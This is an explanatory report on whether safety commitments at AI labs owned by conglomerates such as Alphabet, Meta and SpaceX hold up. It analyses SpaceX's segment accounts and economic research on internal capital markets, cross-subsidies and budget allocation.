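# Do AI safety commitments survive inside cross-subsidized conglomerates?

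## Which AI labs are funded by another business?

Other businesses fund several of the labs that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also makes its money from advertising and runs its own AI labs. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has belonged to SpaceX, a rocket and satellite-internet company, since February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such owner and rely on customers' fees and investors' money.

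All of these labs, or their owners, have made public safety promises, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Keeping these promises takes money and time, so the source of the money may matter. An owner with a profitable business elsewhere can spare its lab the pressure to rush out a product before cash runs low. But it can also set targets that the lab can meet only by rushing, or keep funding a careless lab long after outside investors would have stopped. Economists have studied for decades how large firms fund and discipline their divisions, but almost nobody has tested these effects on AI labs, so much of the argument has to rely on evidence from other industries.

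### The terms

In this report, a *conglomerate* is a firm with several lines of business, related or not, under one headquarters that can move money between them. Each line of business is a *division*, whether or not it is legally a separate company. The *parent*, or *headquarters*, is the company that owns the lab, together with the executives and board who allocate its money.

In a conglomerate, headquarters collects cash from the divisions and decides which of them can spend it. Economists call this an *internal capital market* because it allocates money within a firm roughly as banks and stock markets do between firms. A *cross-subsidy* is money that one division earns and headquarters spends on another that does not cover its own costs and investment. A *stand-alone lab* has no more profitable division to fund it, so it relies on its own revenue and money raised from outside investors.

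A *safety commitment* is a public promise by a lab about testing, safeguards, staffing, disclosure or pausing. *Safety spending* is the staff time and computing power the lab uses, and the release delays it accepts, to make its models safer. A lab can keep a commitment while reducing the spending behind it, because a commitment usually names an activity without specifying the amount. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lab promises to test every major model for dangerous abilities, and forty people spend six weeks on each one, or 240 person-weeks. Two years later, the same forty people have two weeks to test three models, or about 27 person-weeks per model. The lab has kept its promise and its staff, but its testing per model has fallen by almost nine-tenths.

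The cost of delay is the hardest to see from outside. Spending on salaries and chips appears in a lab's accounts, but if the lab holds a release for a month to run more tests, the accounts don't show the month of sales it lost.

### The labs and their owners

| Lab | Owner, late 2026 | Where the money mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Advertising, then cloud computing |
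| Meta's AI units | Meta | Advertising |
| xAI | SpaceX | Satellite internet, rented computing power, outside finance |
| Amazon's AI units | Amazon | Cloud computing and retail |
| Microsoft's AI units | Microsoft | Business software and cloud computing |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing |
| OpenAI | No corporate parent | Customers and outside investors |
| Anthropic | No corporate parent; listed on the stock market since November 2026 | Customers and outside investors |

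Some of the first six rows are better examples of a subsidy than others. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba sell computing power and AI services to other firms, so some of their AI spending is ordinary investment in a business with paying customers. Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, and the added revenue may cover the cost of that use. To tell whether a lab is subsidized, one has to know its costs, its revenue and who covers the difference, not just who owns it.

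### SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX's AI finances are unusually visible to outsiders because the company reports AI as a separate line of business. Accounting rules require listed firms to publish results for each major line of business (*segment reporting*), but the results of a lab within a larger line may not be shown separately. SpaceX has three segments: Space, which builds and flies rockets; Connectivity, which is mostly the satellite-internet service Starlink; and AI. The table below gives 2025 figures, in billions of dollars, from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed in June 2026 before selling shares to the public. The last column subtracts capital spending from adjusted EBITDA.

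| Segment | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 | −3.2 |
| Connectivity | 11.4 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| AI | 3.2 | −6.4 | −1.2 | 12.7 | −14.0 |
| Whole company | 18.7 | −2.6 | 6.6 | 20.7 | −14.2 |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the segment, including depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over the years of its use. Adjusted EBITDA adds back depreciation and a few other costs, chiefly pay in shares, that mostly used no cash that year. It is only a rough guide to the cash that a segment's daily business brings in, because it excludes interest, tax and customers' prepayments, among other things. Capital spending is money spent on data centres, satellites and launch sites.

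The obvious reading of the table is that Starlink paid for AI. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion, while Connectivity, which includes Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Space Daily's *Most people think of SpaceX as a rocket company* (2026) stressed that no other segment made an operating profit. SpaceX has encouraged this reading in a fact sheet for investors, which credited Connectivity's earnings with "allowing us to continue investing" in new markets.

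The $6.4 billion loss understates how much cash the AI segment needed. It includes $3.6 billion of depreciation on equipment that had mostly been paid for already, and it leaves out nearly all of the $12.7 billion of new equipment. The segment's cash shortfall was about $14 billion, more than twice the reported loss.

Starlink could not have covered AI's shortfall in 2025. Its segment, Connectivity, had $3.0 billion left after its own investment, but Space was short by $3.2 billion, so the two older businesses together had nothing to spare. Even if Space was funded from elsewhere and Connectivity's whole surplus went to AI, that surplus would have covered only about a fifth of AI's shortfall. Based on these figures, the cross-subsidy was between zero and $3 billion. Outside financing was far larger. SpaceX raised $16.1 billion that year from debt and similar financing, all of it for the AI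 segment, and repaid $6.9 billion of older debt. It raised another $18.8 billion across the group by selling shares.

Even the $3 billion is probably too high, because SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and when companies under common control merge, accountants recast earlier years' results as if the companies had already been combined. SpaceX notes this in the May version of its prospectus. Throughout 2025, xAI had its own lenders and shareholders. The $14 billion gap is better evidence of the burden SpaceX took on with xAI than of what Starlink's subscribers had paid for.

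A clearer example of a parent company's help came in March 2026, when SpaceX borrowed $20 billion to pay off the debts of xAI and of X, the social network that xAI had absorbed. It used a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing. The debts included notes on which xAI owed 12.5% interest. The new loan's interest rate was a benchmark rate plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points, depending on SpaceX's credit rating. In June, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026) set out SpaceX's plan to repay the bridge loan with bonds.

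Starlink was clearly part of the deal, even if none of its profit went to xAI. The lenders barred SpaceX from selling Starlink's assets out of the group and capped SpaceX's net debt at 3.75 times its yearly EBITDA (4.25 times for a while after a large acquisition). By the company's own measure, Connectivity's EBITDA in 2025 was larger than the whole company's, because AI's was negative. Starlink's earnings therefore gave SpaceX the capacity to borrow, and xAI got the use of it. This is not a cross-subsidy in the strict sense, but it may have much the same effect for xAI, which no longer has to persuade lenders based on its own prospects.

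SpaceX also says that if it needs fewer data centres than it expected, it "may reduce future capital expenditures in this segment" and move the money to other segments according to business priorities. An internal capital market like this can either increase or reduce a lab's funding.

Launches are one way SpaceX could help its AI segment with almost no visible transfer of money. SpaceX books no revenue when its rockets launch its own Starlink satellites; it adds the launch cost to the value of the satellites. Space Daily counted 122 such internal launches among the 165 Falcon launches in 2025. Charging a market price for them would raise the Space segment's reported surplus and lower Connectivity's, leaving the combined surplus unchanged. The company also expects to give the AI segment a significant amount of launch capacity for data centres in orbit. If it accounts for those launches in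 the same way, the AI segment will get them at cost, and outsiders will see no payment between segments.

### When AI revenue passed Starlink's

By mid-2026, the AI segment's operating losses were shrinking, but its investment was not. The segment lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, about half its first-quarter loss, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Its capital spending that quarter was $15.83 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026), more than four times the three segments' combined adjusted EBITDA of $3.54 billion.

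AI revenue then overtook Starlink's. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for AI, which SpaceX had renamed "Super Intelligence", and $5.25 billion for Connectivity. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which Connectivity supplied $2.37 billion, leaving about $0.4 billion for Space and AI together. The second-quarter figures imply that Space lost about $0.6 billion in that quarter. If it lost the same amount in the third, AI made an operating profit of around $1 billion. The AI segment therefore very likely no longer needed a subsidy for its running costs.

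The AI segment still needed a great deal of help paying for its investment. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that capital spending on AI was $16.4 billion in the quarter. That alone exceeded the segment's revenue by $8.9 billion, and operating costs made the gap larger. The gap was not about to close, either. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief told analysts to expect total capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter.

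These figures cover the whole segment rather than xAI the lab, which is the main weakness of SpaceX as a test case. The segment also contains X, which sells advertising; Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought in 2026; and a large business that rents out computing power. That business's biggest known customer is Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI. SpaceX disclosed in May that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after lower payments in May and June. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the segment's third-quarter revenue. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* took the deal as proof that the data centres have commercial value apart from any model SpaceX trains in them.

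If so, a good part of the $16.4 billion was an ordinary investment in data centres for a paying tenant, not a subsidy to a lab. Grok may still be losing money, with Anthropic's rent covering the loss inside the segment. Outsiders cannot check this, because SpaceX reports the segment's costs under headings such as research and development or selling and administration, without separating Grok from X. It has no heading for safety either, but the rental business does put a price on the computing used for safety tests. Either side can end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX says it can take capacity back for its own projects if it needs to. When a tenant is waiting, SpaceX gives up rent for every hour of computing that xAI spends testing a model.

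### Hard cases

The SpaceX figures suggest that a practical way to classify a lab is by whom it would have to persuade if it needed another billion dollars next quarter. In 2025, xAI would have had to persuade lenders and investors. Since the merger, it has to persuade SpaceX's management, which in turn goes to the lenders.

Alphabet and Meta pass this test as conglomerates. By late 2026 AI spending had pushed both into negative *free cash flow*, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations, and both had turned to outside borrowing. This borrowing adds to the subsidy from advertising rather than replacing it. Suppose a firm's advertising leaves 100 after its own costs and investment, and its AI work needs 130. The cross-subsidy is 100, and the parent borrows the other 30. At SpaceX in 2025 the cross-subsidy was close to zero. Alphabet and Meta are therefore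 better examples of cross-subsidy in the strict sense, although SpaceX has the more informative accounts.

A parent company that needs to borrow protects its lab less than one that can pay for everything out of its own earnings, because it has to listen to the people who supply the money and can pass their impatience on to the lab. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading on the day of its second-quarter results, a fall that SiliconANGLE attributed to capital spending.

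DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, fits the definition less neatly. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. No corporate headquarters divides a budget between the two, but Liang controls both and has moved money from the fund to the lab, which is the part of the definition that matters for financial pressure. It seems right to count DeepSeek as funded by another business in its early years. DeepSeek is a much worse guide to how headquarters behave, because it lacks most of what economists study in a conglomerate: rival divisions that compete for the same cash, a board, and public shareholders who can object. Common control also does not remove financial pressure by itself. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI in 2025, and xAI still borrowed at 12.5%.

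Anthropic, by contrast, has a great deal of conglomerate money but no parent company. Google and Amazon have both bought stakes in it, and both sell it computing power. Some of Google's advertising profit has therefore gone into a lab outside Google. But shareholders cannot demand their money back, and a minority stake does not let Google or Amazon set Anthropic's budget or move its staff to another division. Anthropic has to raise any further money from customers, lenders or shareholders, who have included the general public since November 2026. That makes it a stand-alone lab, although its powerful suppliers also own part of it and compete with it. OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large minority stake, is a stand-alone lab for the same reason.

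## How does a headquarters decide what each division gets?

Alphabet can set Google DeepMind's budget and change it from one quarter to the next. Economists have several theories of how a headquarters uses this power, but they developed them for ordinary conglomerates, so applying them to an AI lab and its safety work takes some inference. A theory can also have different implications for the lab's total budget and for the part spent on safety.

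### What an owner can do that a bank cannot

*Internal Versus External Capital Markets* (Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994) compares money from headquarters with a bank loan. In both cases a single large funder can monitor the project, but only headquarters owns it. Ownership here means having *residual control rights*, the right to decide anything about an asset that no contract has settled. A bank has no such right as long as the borrower repays.

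Their example is a funder who notices that a plant's equipment needs repair. An owner can send in workers to fix it, but a bank can only suggest the repair. The manager may refuse, especially if the repair mainly raises the equipment's resale value if the project fails, or he may demand a share of the gain for agreeing. Banks therefore look for problems less carefully than owners do. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an inspection costs 10 and leads to repairs worth 15 to the funder. An owner keeps all 15 and comes out 5 ahead. A bank that has to leave the manager 40% of the gain keeps only 9, which is less than the inspection costs, so it doesn't inspect.

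Like maintenance, safety testing costs money now, may prevent a loss later, and may not appeal to the people running the lab. A parent company can order more tests or a later release, while a lender can only ask for them. But in this theory, the owner inspects because it keeps the gain. If most of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on strangers, the parent gains much less from looking for it. The parent's control rights also let it stop the testing. The theory therefore predicts that a parent has more influence over a lab's safety work than a lender would, but not that it will use that influence well.

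The prediction for the lab's total budget is mixed too. A parent risks less than a bank because it can reuse a failed project's assets. Gertner and colleagues imagine two biotechnology projects with one funder. If one fails, a bank has to sell that project's assets to the other, probably for less than their full value, whereas an owner can combine the two. Similarly, a parent could move a failed AI lab's data centres to its cloud business. But managers put in less effort when headquarters can take some of what their effort creates. That could hurt safety as well as products, since a good deal of safety work, such as investigating an odd test result, is hard to write into a contract.

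The model also assumes that headquarters behaves sensibly. Gertner and colleagues point out that closer monitoring puts headquarters staff in more contact with the managers they monitor, and those managers may win them over. An AI lab's leaders could win over headquarters staff in the same way.

### Picking winners

*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) gives the most favourable account of conglomerates. Suppose two businesses could each borrow 1, and one would earn 30% on the money and the other 5%. As separate firms, they earn 0.35 in total. A bank cannot improve on this by refusing the weaker firm and lending 2 to the stronger, because the weaker firm can borrow from another bank. A headquarters that owns both can borrow 2 against their combined assets and give it all to the stronger one, which earns 0.60. This is called *winner-picking*,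 and it creates value even if the group can borrow no more than its parts could separately.

Winner-picking can work even when the chief executive is self-interested. One who mainly wants to run a large company will usually prefer a valuable company to a worthless one of the same size, and so will rank the divisions in roughly the right order, except for pet projects. Stein also argues that winner-picking may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects, probably because similar projects are easier to compare. By that reasoning, Microsoft should find it easier to compare an AI project with a cloud project than SpaceX does to compare an AI project with a rocket project.

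An AI lab that headquarters considers its best opportunity can be expected to get a larger total budget than it could raise alone, and to lose the money when something else looks better. SpaceX has warned of such a shift, saying it may move capital spending from AI to its other segments.

What each division gets also depends on how much cash the parent has. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) models a two-division firm that can run low on cash and finds it expensive to raise more. When the firm has plenty, it favours the more productive division, as in Stein's account. When cash is scarce, it favours the less risky one, and may even sell a productive division to raise money. Risk here means unpredictable cash flow, not the danger an AI model poses. An AI lab with high costs and uncertain revenue would therefore do well under a rich parent, but the parent's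 support would be least reliable when the whole group is short of money.

Safety is in a weaker position than the lab as a whole. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that spending another 1 on capability, meaning work that makes models more useful or powerful, brings in 1.3. Spending it on testing instead would lower the chance of an accident costing 200 by one percentage point, which saves 2 on average, so testing is the better use of the money for society as a whole. But if the firm would bear only a quarter of the accident's cost, testing saves it 0.5, which is less than it would get from capability. Testing is the better investment for the firm only if it would bear more than 65% of the cost.

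Headquarters may give little weight even to the 0.5. An accident that did not happen leaves no entry in the accounts, and nobody can be sure that the testing prevented it. A headquarters that ranks projects by measured results will therefore credit capability with 1.3 and testing with close to nothing. It can give safety too little even when it picks winners correctly by the measures it has.

Some safety work does have a measurable return. If business customers refuse to buy a chatbot that leaks their data, preventing leaks brings in revenue. The theory therefore predicts some safety spending, but with a bias towards problems that customers notice and away from rare accidents that would mostly harm other people. Stand-alone labs have the same bias, since they also have to earn a return. In a conglomerate, though, safety work competes for money with satellites, warehouses and advertising software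 as well as with the lab's own products.

### Paying managers with other people's budgets

Some economists doubt that money inside a firm goes to the best projects. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, by Scharfstein and Stein, models a firm whose division managers can spend their time either running their divisions or making themselves attractive to other employers, for example by speaking at conferences. The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting it, so he spends more time on his outside prospects. The chief executive then has to offer him more to stay.

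The chief executive could offer the manager cash, but it would come from a budget she could otherwise spend on things she enjoys or leave unspent to raise profits and her own bonus. She would rather offer a bigger investment budget, which managers also value. Suppose the manager wants something worth 1 to him, and he and the chief executive each get a private benefit of 5% of the output they oversee. She can move 20 of investment from the stronger division, where it would have produced 24, to his, where it produces 20. He gains 5% of 20, which is 1. Total output falls by 4, and she loses 5% of that, or 0.2. She loses much less than if she paid him 1 in cash, but the shareholders are worse off.

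Giving one manager part of another division's budget to keep him from leaving only works when the divisions are unequal. The stronger division's manager has to be satisfied enough with his job to stay after losing some of his budget. If both divisions are weak, taking money from one manager to please the other makes the first want to leave too, and the chief executive might as well pay both in cash.

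*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) reaches a similar result without assuming that the chief executive is self-interested. In its model, each division chooses between an investment that helps the whole firm and one that mainly helps itself. NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of an earlier version, gives the example of Gucci handbags and perfume. Both sell better if both divisions protect the brand, but either division could raise its own profits by cutting quality and letting the other share the damage. Managers are more tempted to do this when their divisions have very different resources or prospects. Headquarters can reduce this temptation by moving money from the division with better prospects to the one with worse prospects.

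Both models lead to *corporate socialism*, in which strong divisions subsidize weak ones. In *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, Matvos and Seru (2011) estimate that an average two-division American conglomerate invested as if its weaker division were 12% more productive than it was and its stronger one 9% less. The causes differ between the two models. Scharfstein and Stein expect the worst distortions where the chief executive has little personal stake in the firm's value, so their mechanism should be weaker at Meta and SpaceX, whose founders own large blocks of shares. In the model of Rajan and colleagues, headquarters moves the money for the shareholders' benefit, so a founder's stake would not stop it.

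How corporate socialism affects an AI lab depends on whether the lab is a weak division or a strong one. In these models, a weak division is one that makes poor use of new investment, whether or not it makes money today. A loss-making lab with excellent prospects therefore counts as strong and would get too little, while a lab that has fallen behind its rivals would get too much.

Outside job offers complicate this, perhaps more in AI than in most industries. Scharfstein and Stein consider what happens if managers in better industries also find it easier to get such offers. A mild effect leaves their result intact, but a strong enough one reverses it, so that the strong division gets the extra money. AI could well be such a case, because competitors have most reason to hire the people behind a successful model. The theory then predicts that the lab's budget will depend partly on whether its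 leaders can credibly threaten to leave, but it doesn't firmly predict how large that budget will be.

The same bargaining could take place inside the lab, although neither model covers this. A lab's head can offer computing power to whichever team she is most afraid of losing. A safety team might therefore get more if its members have good offers elsewhere, but not otherwise, however useful its work. Shareholders could do little about it. Scharfstein and Stein assume that outside investors can set a firm's total budget but cannot control it line by line, which seems true of most shareholders. An investor who wants a lab to spend more on safety can put in more money, but cannot make sure that it goes to safety.

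The Gucci example applies to safety more directly. A lab that rushes out a careless product may gain users while its parent's other businesses share the damage to the company's reputation. Caution is then an investment that helps the whole firm, and headquarters might be willing to pay for it. But in this model, the money goes to the division with the worse prospects. If that is the older business, headquarters takes money from the lab, and nothing in the model reserves any of the lab's remaining money for safety.

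### When the parent keeps paying

A lab with a rich parent may also come to expect its parent to bail it out. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this problem the *soft budget constraint*. He described it in the state-owned firms of socialist economies, which paid little attention to profit because they knew the government would cover their losses. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that the problem can arise without any politics, because a funder cannot recover money it has already spent.

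In their model, a good project needs 1 unit of money and finishes quickly. A poor project needs a second unit, and the funder cannot tell the two apart at the start. If a finished poor project returns 1.4, nobody would knowingly spend 2 on it. But once the first unit is spent, the funder can either spend 1 more to get 1.4 or get nothing, so it pays. People with poor projects can predict this, so they apply even if the funder threatens to stop paying.

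Splitting the money between funders can make the threat to stop funding a poor project credible. If the first funder has only 1 unit, a second one has to pay for completion and will want a share of the return. The first funder then gains less from monitoring the project, so it monitors less carefully and the project becomes less valuable. If the expected return falls from 1.4 to 0.9, finishing the project would lose money. People with poor projects foresee this and don't apply.

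The drawback of this discipline is that funders who won't finish a slow, poor project won't finish a slow, good one either, so capable people choose quick projects with smaller returns. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that dispersed funding puts too much weight on the short term.

For an AI lab's total budget, the model therefore predicts that a parent will keep paying after disappointments that would have ended a stand-alone lab's funding. This could make the lab more or less safe, since a lab that trusts its parent to pay has less reason to rush, but also less reason to fear losing its funding through carelessness. In the model, the parent is patient with slow projects that eventually make a good profit. That patience may extend to a difficult research programme with a product at the end, but the model gives no reason to expect it for safety research that will never earn anything.

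The parent's wealth also limits how soft a division's budget constraint can be. Dewatripont and Maskin note that discipline returns if the original funder can't or won't provide all of the second round of funding itself. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all borrow to help pay for AI, which probably makes their labs' budget constraints harder.

### When earning money doesn't pay

In *The benefit and cost of winner-picking*, Gautier and Heider found that managers with strong future opportunities make less effort to earn money because they expect headquarters to bail them out if they fall short. An AI lab fits this description well. Safety may benefit if the lab puts less effort into rushing products to market, but not if its people work less hard at everything.

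Moving money between divisions can also weaken managers' incentive to earn it. In *Reallocation of corporate resources and managerial incentives in internal capital markets*, Brusco and Panunzi (2005) assumed that managers like to reinvest what their own divisions earn. Suppose each unit of money returns *R* in the worse division and *R* + Δ in the better one, and *p* is the chance that a given division turns out to be the better one. A manager's effort is proportional to *R* + *p*Δ if his division keeps its earnings, but only to *p*(*R* + Δ) if headquarters gives everything to the better division, because he then gains nothing from his effort when the other division is better.

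The difference can be very large. The table uses their formulas with invented values of 1.2 for *R* and 0.4 for Δ. The effort values are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Chance that the division is the better investment | Effort if it keeps its earnings | Effort inside the conglomerate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The division likely to win the money stays almost as motivated, while the one likely to lose nearly stops trying. Even when their chances are equal, the two divisions together earn so much less that the firm would be better off splitting up, although headquarters always allocates the money correctly. With equal chances, the formulas imply that winner-picking is worthwhile only if the better division's return is more than about 2.4 times the other's.

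These figures overstate the effect because the model lets headquarters move all the money to the more profitable division and rules out outside finance. Brusco and Panunzi note that if returns fell as investment grew, the less profitable division would keep some money and its manager would keep some motivation. But their main result still holds when the firm can also pay managers bonuses, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

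They find the effect worst when a division that earns a lot of cash now is paired with one that earns little but has good growth prospects. An advertising business that pays for an AI lab roughly fits this description. The theory predicts that the lab will get a large share of the group's money, but there may be less money to share. Something similar could happen to safety inside the lab. If a safety team finds a way to test models with half the computing power, and the lab gives the saved computing power to capabilities work, the team has little reason to look for the next improvement.

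### Three ways to cut a budget

These theories all explain how money moves between divisions, but not how a lab divides its own budget, which can matter more for safety than the total. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

A lab inside a conglomerate asks headquarters for 40, with 36 for capability and 4 for safety, and gets 30. A stand-alone lab with the same plans also wants 40, but it can raise only 20 because investors have become nervous. Each lab could cut both items in proportion, fix safety's amount in advance and cut only capability, or fund capability first and give safety whatever remains.

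| Budgeting rule | Safety at the parent-funded lab (30 in total) | Safety at the stand-alone lab (20 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in proportion | 3 | 2 |
| Fix safety in advance | 4 | 4 |
| Fund capability first | 0 | 0 |

The parent has given its lab 10 more than the stand-alone lab could raise, but it hasn't set how the lab splits its budget. With proportional cuts, 1 of that 10 goes to safety, and with either of the other rules, none does. Changing the rule has a much larger effect than the parent's money. Moving from "capability first" to a fixed amount adds 4 to safety spending at both labs. A stand-alone lab that fixes its safety budget spends more on safety than a parent-funded lab that makes proportional cuts, even though its total budget is a third smaller.

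Funding capability first is especially hard on safety because cuts come out of safety first. A 10% cut, from 40 to 36, eliminates safety funding completely. A larger budget might not help either. If headquarters granted 60 and the lab's capability teams found uses for all of it, safety would still get nothing.

A fixed amount doesn't grow with the lab's budget. If the budget rises from 40 to 100 and safety stays at 4, safety's share falls from 10% to 4%. With a fixed share, safety funding would grow with the budget, but it would also fall with every cut, as in the first row of the table.

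The table also leaves out release delays, where a parent's money may help more directly, unless headquarters has set the lab a deadline.

A parent that picks winners by measured returns will tend to fund capability first, because safety looks like the worst investment. Bargaining could produce almost any split, depending on which teams the lab is afraid to lose. But as the owner, a parent also has the control rights to set a fixed safety budget and check that the lab spends it, which ordinary shareholders and lenders would find much harder to do. Its profits alone may give it little reason to use those rights to protect safety spending, though.

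## Does internal funding protect long-term work or starve it?

Since the 1990s, economists have tested these theories on ordinary conglomerates, mostly by measuring capital spending, which American firms have reported by segment since the late 1970s. Segment reports leave out safety spending, so the tests don't measure safety directly, but they show how secure a division's long-term plans are when headquarters controls the money. A smaller group of studies looks at research, which is closer to safety work because both can cost money for years before anyone knows whether the spending was worth it.

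### The oil price fall of 1986

When headquarters moves money between divisions, a downturn in one can reduce investment in others. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, tested this using the 1986 oil price collapse, when many large oil companies also owned businesses in other industries. If those businesses had invested according to their own prospects, the collapse should have had little effect on their investment. Lamont found that the oil companies cut their non-oil investment significantly compared with the median for the same industries. Most of the decline came in units that the rest of the company had subsidized the year before.

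In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997), Calvin Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, re-examined Lamont's 26 companies and doubted that a shortage of money had forced the cuts. If a company that had enough cash in 1985 cut investment in 1986 because it ran short, its cash flow must have fallen by more than its investment did. Only 12 of the 26 met this condition. Of the rest, six had higher cash flow than the year before, seven cut investment by more than their cash flow fell, and one invested more. DuPont cut capital spending by $309 million even though its cash flow rose by over $750 million. Together the companies held $31.5 billion in cash and securities, more than their capital spending for the whole year, and over half of them bought back their own shares. Schnure found only two, Fina and Zapata, that were clearly short of money.

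This makes it hard to maintain that most of the parents had no choice but to cut. But Schnure's explanation, that the companies had fewer projects worth funding, works better for oil wells than for businesses outside oil, and it doesn't explain why those businesses fell behind others in their industries. Possibly both economists are right about the facts, and the companies cut their other businesses when they could have afforded not to. That would be worse for an AI lab than Lamont's original explanation, because a parent with plenty of cash might still respond to a bad year in advertising by cutting spending everywhere. However, the evidence covers only one year and 26 companies.

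### Whose cash does a division spend?

Shin and Stulz (1996), in *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*, used a much larger sample of about 3,000 American firms between 1980 and 1992. They estimated how much a division's capital spending changed with its own cash flow from the year before and with the cash flow of the firm's other divisions. The table gives their results for large firms with at least five divisions. Each figure is the change in a division's capital spending, as a percentage of its assets, when the cash flow in question rises by 10% of the assets that produced it.

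| Division | Its own cash flow rises | Other divisions' cash flow rises |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Largest | 0.73 | −0.06 |

Only the 0.65 and the 0.73 are statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest division's spending depended on its own earnings, while the smallest division's depended on the rest of the firm's results, with no detectable effect from its own. An effect of 0.65 is modest but not trivial, since net capital spending averaged only 3% to 4% of a division's assets in the full sample. The published version of the study, *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?* (1998), reaches a milder conclusion about diversified firms in general, finding that other divisions' cash matters, but significantly less than a division's own.

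Shin and Stulz also found that the money didn't seem to go where it would do the most good. A division with better prospects than its sister divisions was no more likely to benefit from their cash than one with worse prospects. They suggest that each division's share of the budget is slow to change, so all divisions gain in a good year and lose in a bad one. This is the proportional cut from the three budgeting rules above, applied between divisions instead of inside a lab.

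Other divisions' cash had no significant effect on the smallest division in firms with below-median debt, or in firms that the stock market valued highly relative to their assets. Such firms can borrow cheaply, so they have less need to make all their divisions share the effects of a bad year. This is mildly reassuring for labs at companies like Microsoft and Alphabet, as long as investors continue to value those companies highly.

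### Strong industries and weak ones

To judge whether a division gets too much or too little funding, economists usually measure its prospects with *Tobin's q*, the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A high q means that investors expect a dollar of new investment to be worth more than a dollar. A division has no share price of its own, so economists use the typical q of stand-alone firms in its industry.

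*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) compared the divisions of 165 conglomerates in 1979 with stand-alone firms. The divisions tended to invest less than the stand-alone firms in high-q manufacturing industries and more in low-q industries. This pattern, which corporate socialism would produce, was strongest in the conglomerates' smaller divisions and in firms whose managers owned little stock. By 1994 only 53 of the 165 were still independent, diversified conglomerates. Another 55 had sold off unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and their investment had become more like that of stand-alone firms.

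But divisions may differ from stand-alone firms for reasons unrelated to headquarters. *Learning about Internal Capital Markets from Corporate Spinoffs* (Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein, 2002) therefore compares the same businesses before and after they left their parents. In a *spin-off*, a company turns a division into a separate listed firm and gives the shares to its own shareholders, as General Mills did with Kenner Parker Toys in 1985. No cash changes hands, so leaving doesn't make the division richer or poorer. In 160 spin-offs between 1981 and 1996, the newly independent firms' investment followed their industries' q more closely than it had under the parent. Firms in low-q industries tended to cut investment relative to their peers, and those in high-q industries tended to increase it. The change came mainly from the 90 spin-offs whose business was unrelated to the parent's, and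 from those where the parent's share price rose on the news.

Parents choose which divisions to spin off, which weakens this evidence. If they use spin-offs to fix bad budgeting, the sample is skewed toward the worst cases, as Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein acknowledge. Not every spin-off study finds that strong divisions subsidize weak ones, either. Ahn's *Efficiency of the internal capital markets and corporate spinoff decision* found that headquarters allocated funds badly before spin-offs, but it found little evidence that low-q divisions overinvested or received money from the others. Feldman's *Corporate Spin-Offs and Capital Allocation Decisions* (2016) found that companies matched investment to opportunities better after a spin-off, though part of the improvement faded.

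### Are the comparisons fair?

Much of this evidence estimates a division's q from that of other firms in its industry, which can misrepresent the division's prospects. Suppose a conglomerate's software division sells accounting programs to a shrinking group of customers, while most stand-alone software firms are booming. Headquarters is right to invest little in the division, but a researcher relying on the industry's high q would conclude that headquarters has neglected a strong division. Matvos and Seru cite the economists Judith Chevalier and Belén Villalonga, among others, on the bias that such errors can cause. The accounting data add to the problem, because a reported line of business may combine several quite different units.

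Comparing conglomerates with stand-alone firms also raises a selection problem, because firms don't become conglomerates at random. Villalonga and others argue that the decision reflects what a firm is good at. Early studies found that conglomerates sold for less than a comparable set of stand-alone firms, and many economists took this *diversification discount* as a sign of wasted money. *The Bright Side of Diversification* (Koh, Wang and You, 2020) reports that the discount disappeared, and sometimes became a premium, when later work by Villalonga and others corrected for selection and measurement. *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, a survey chapter by Maksimovic and Phillips, argues that different and changing investment opportunities can explain both the discount and how conglomerates allocate money.

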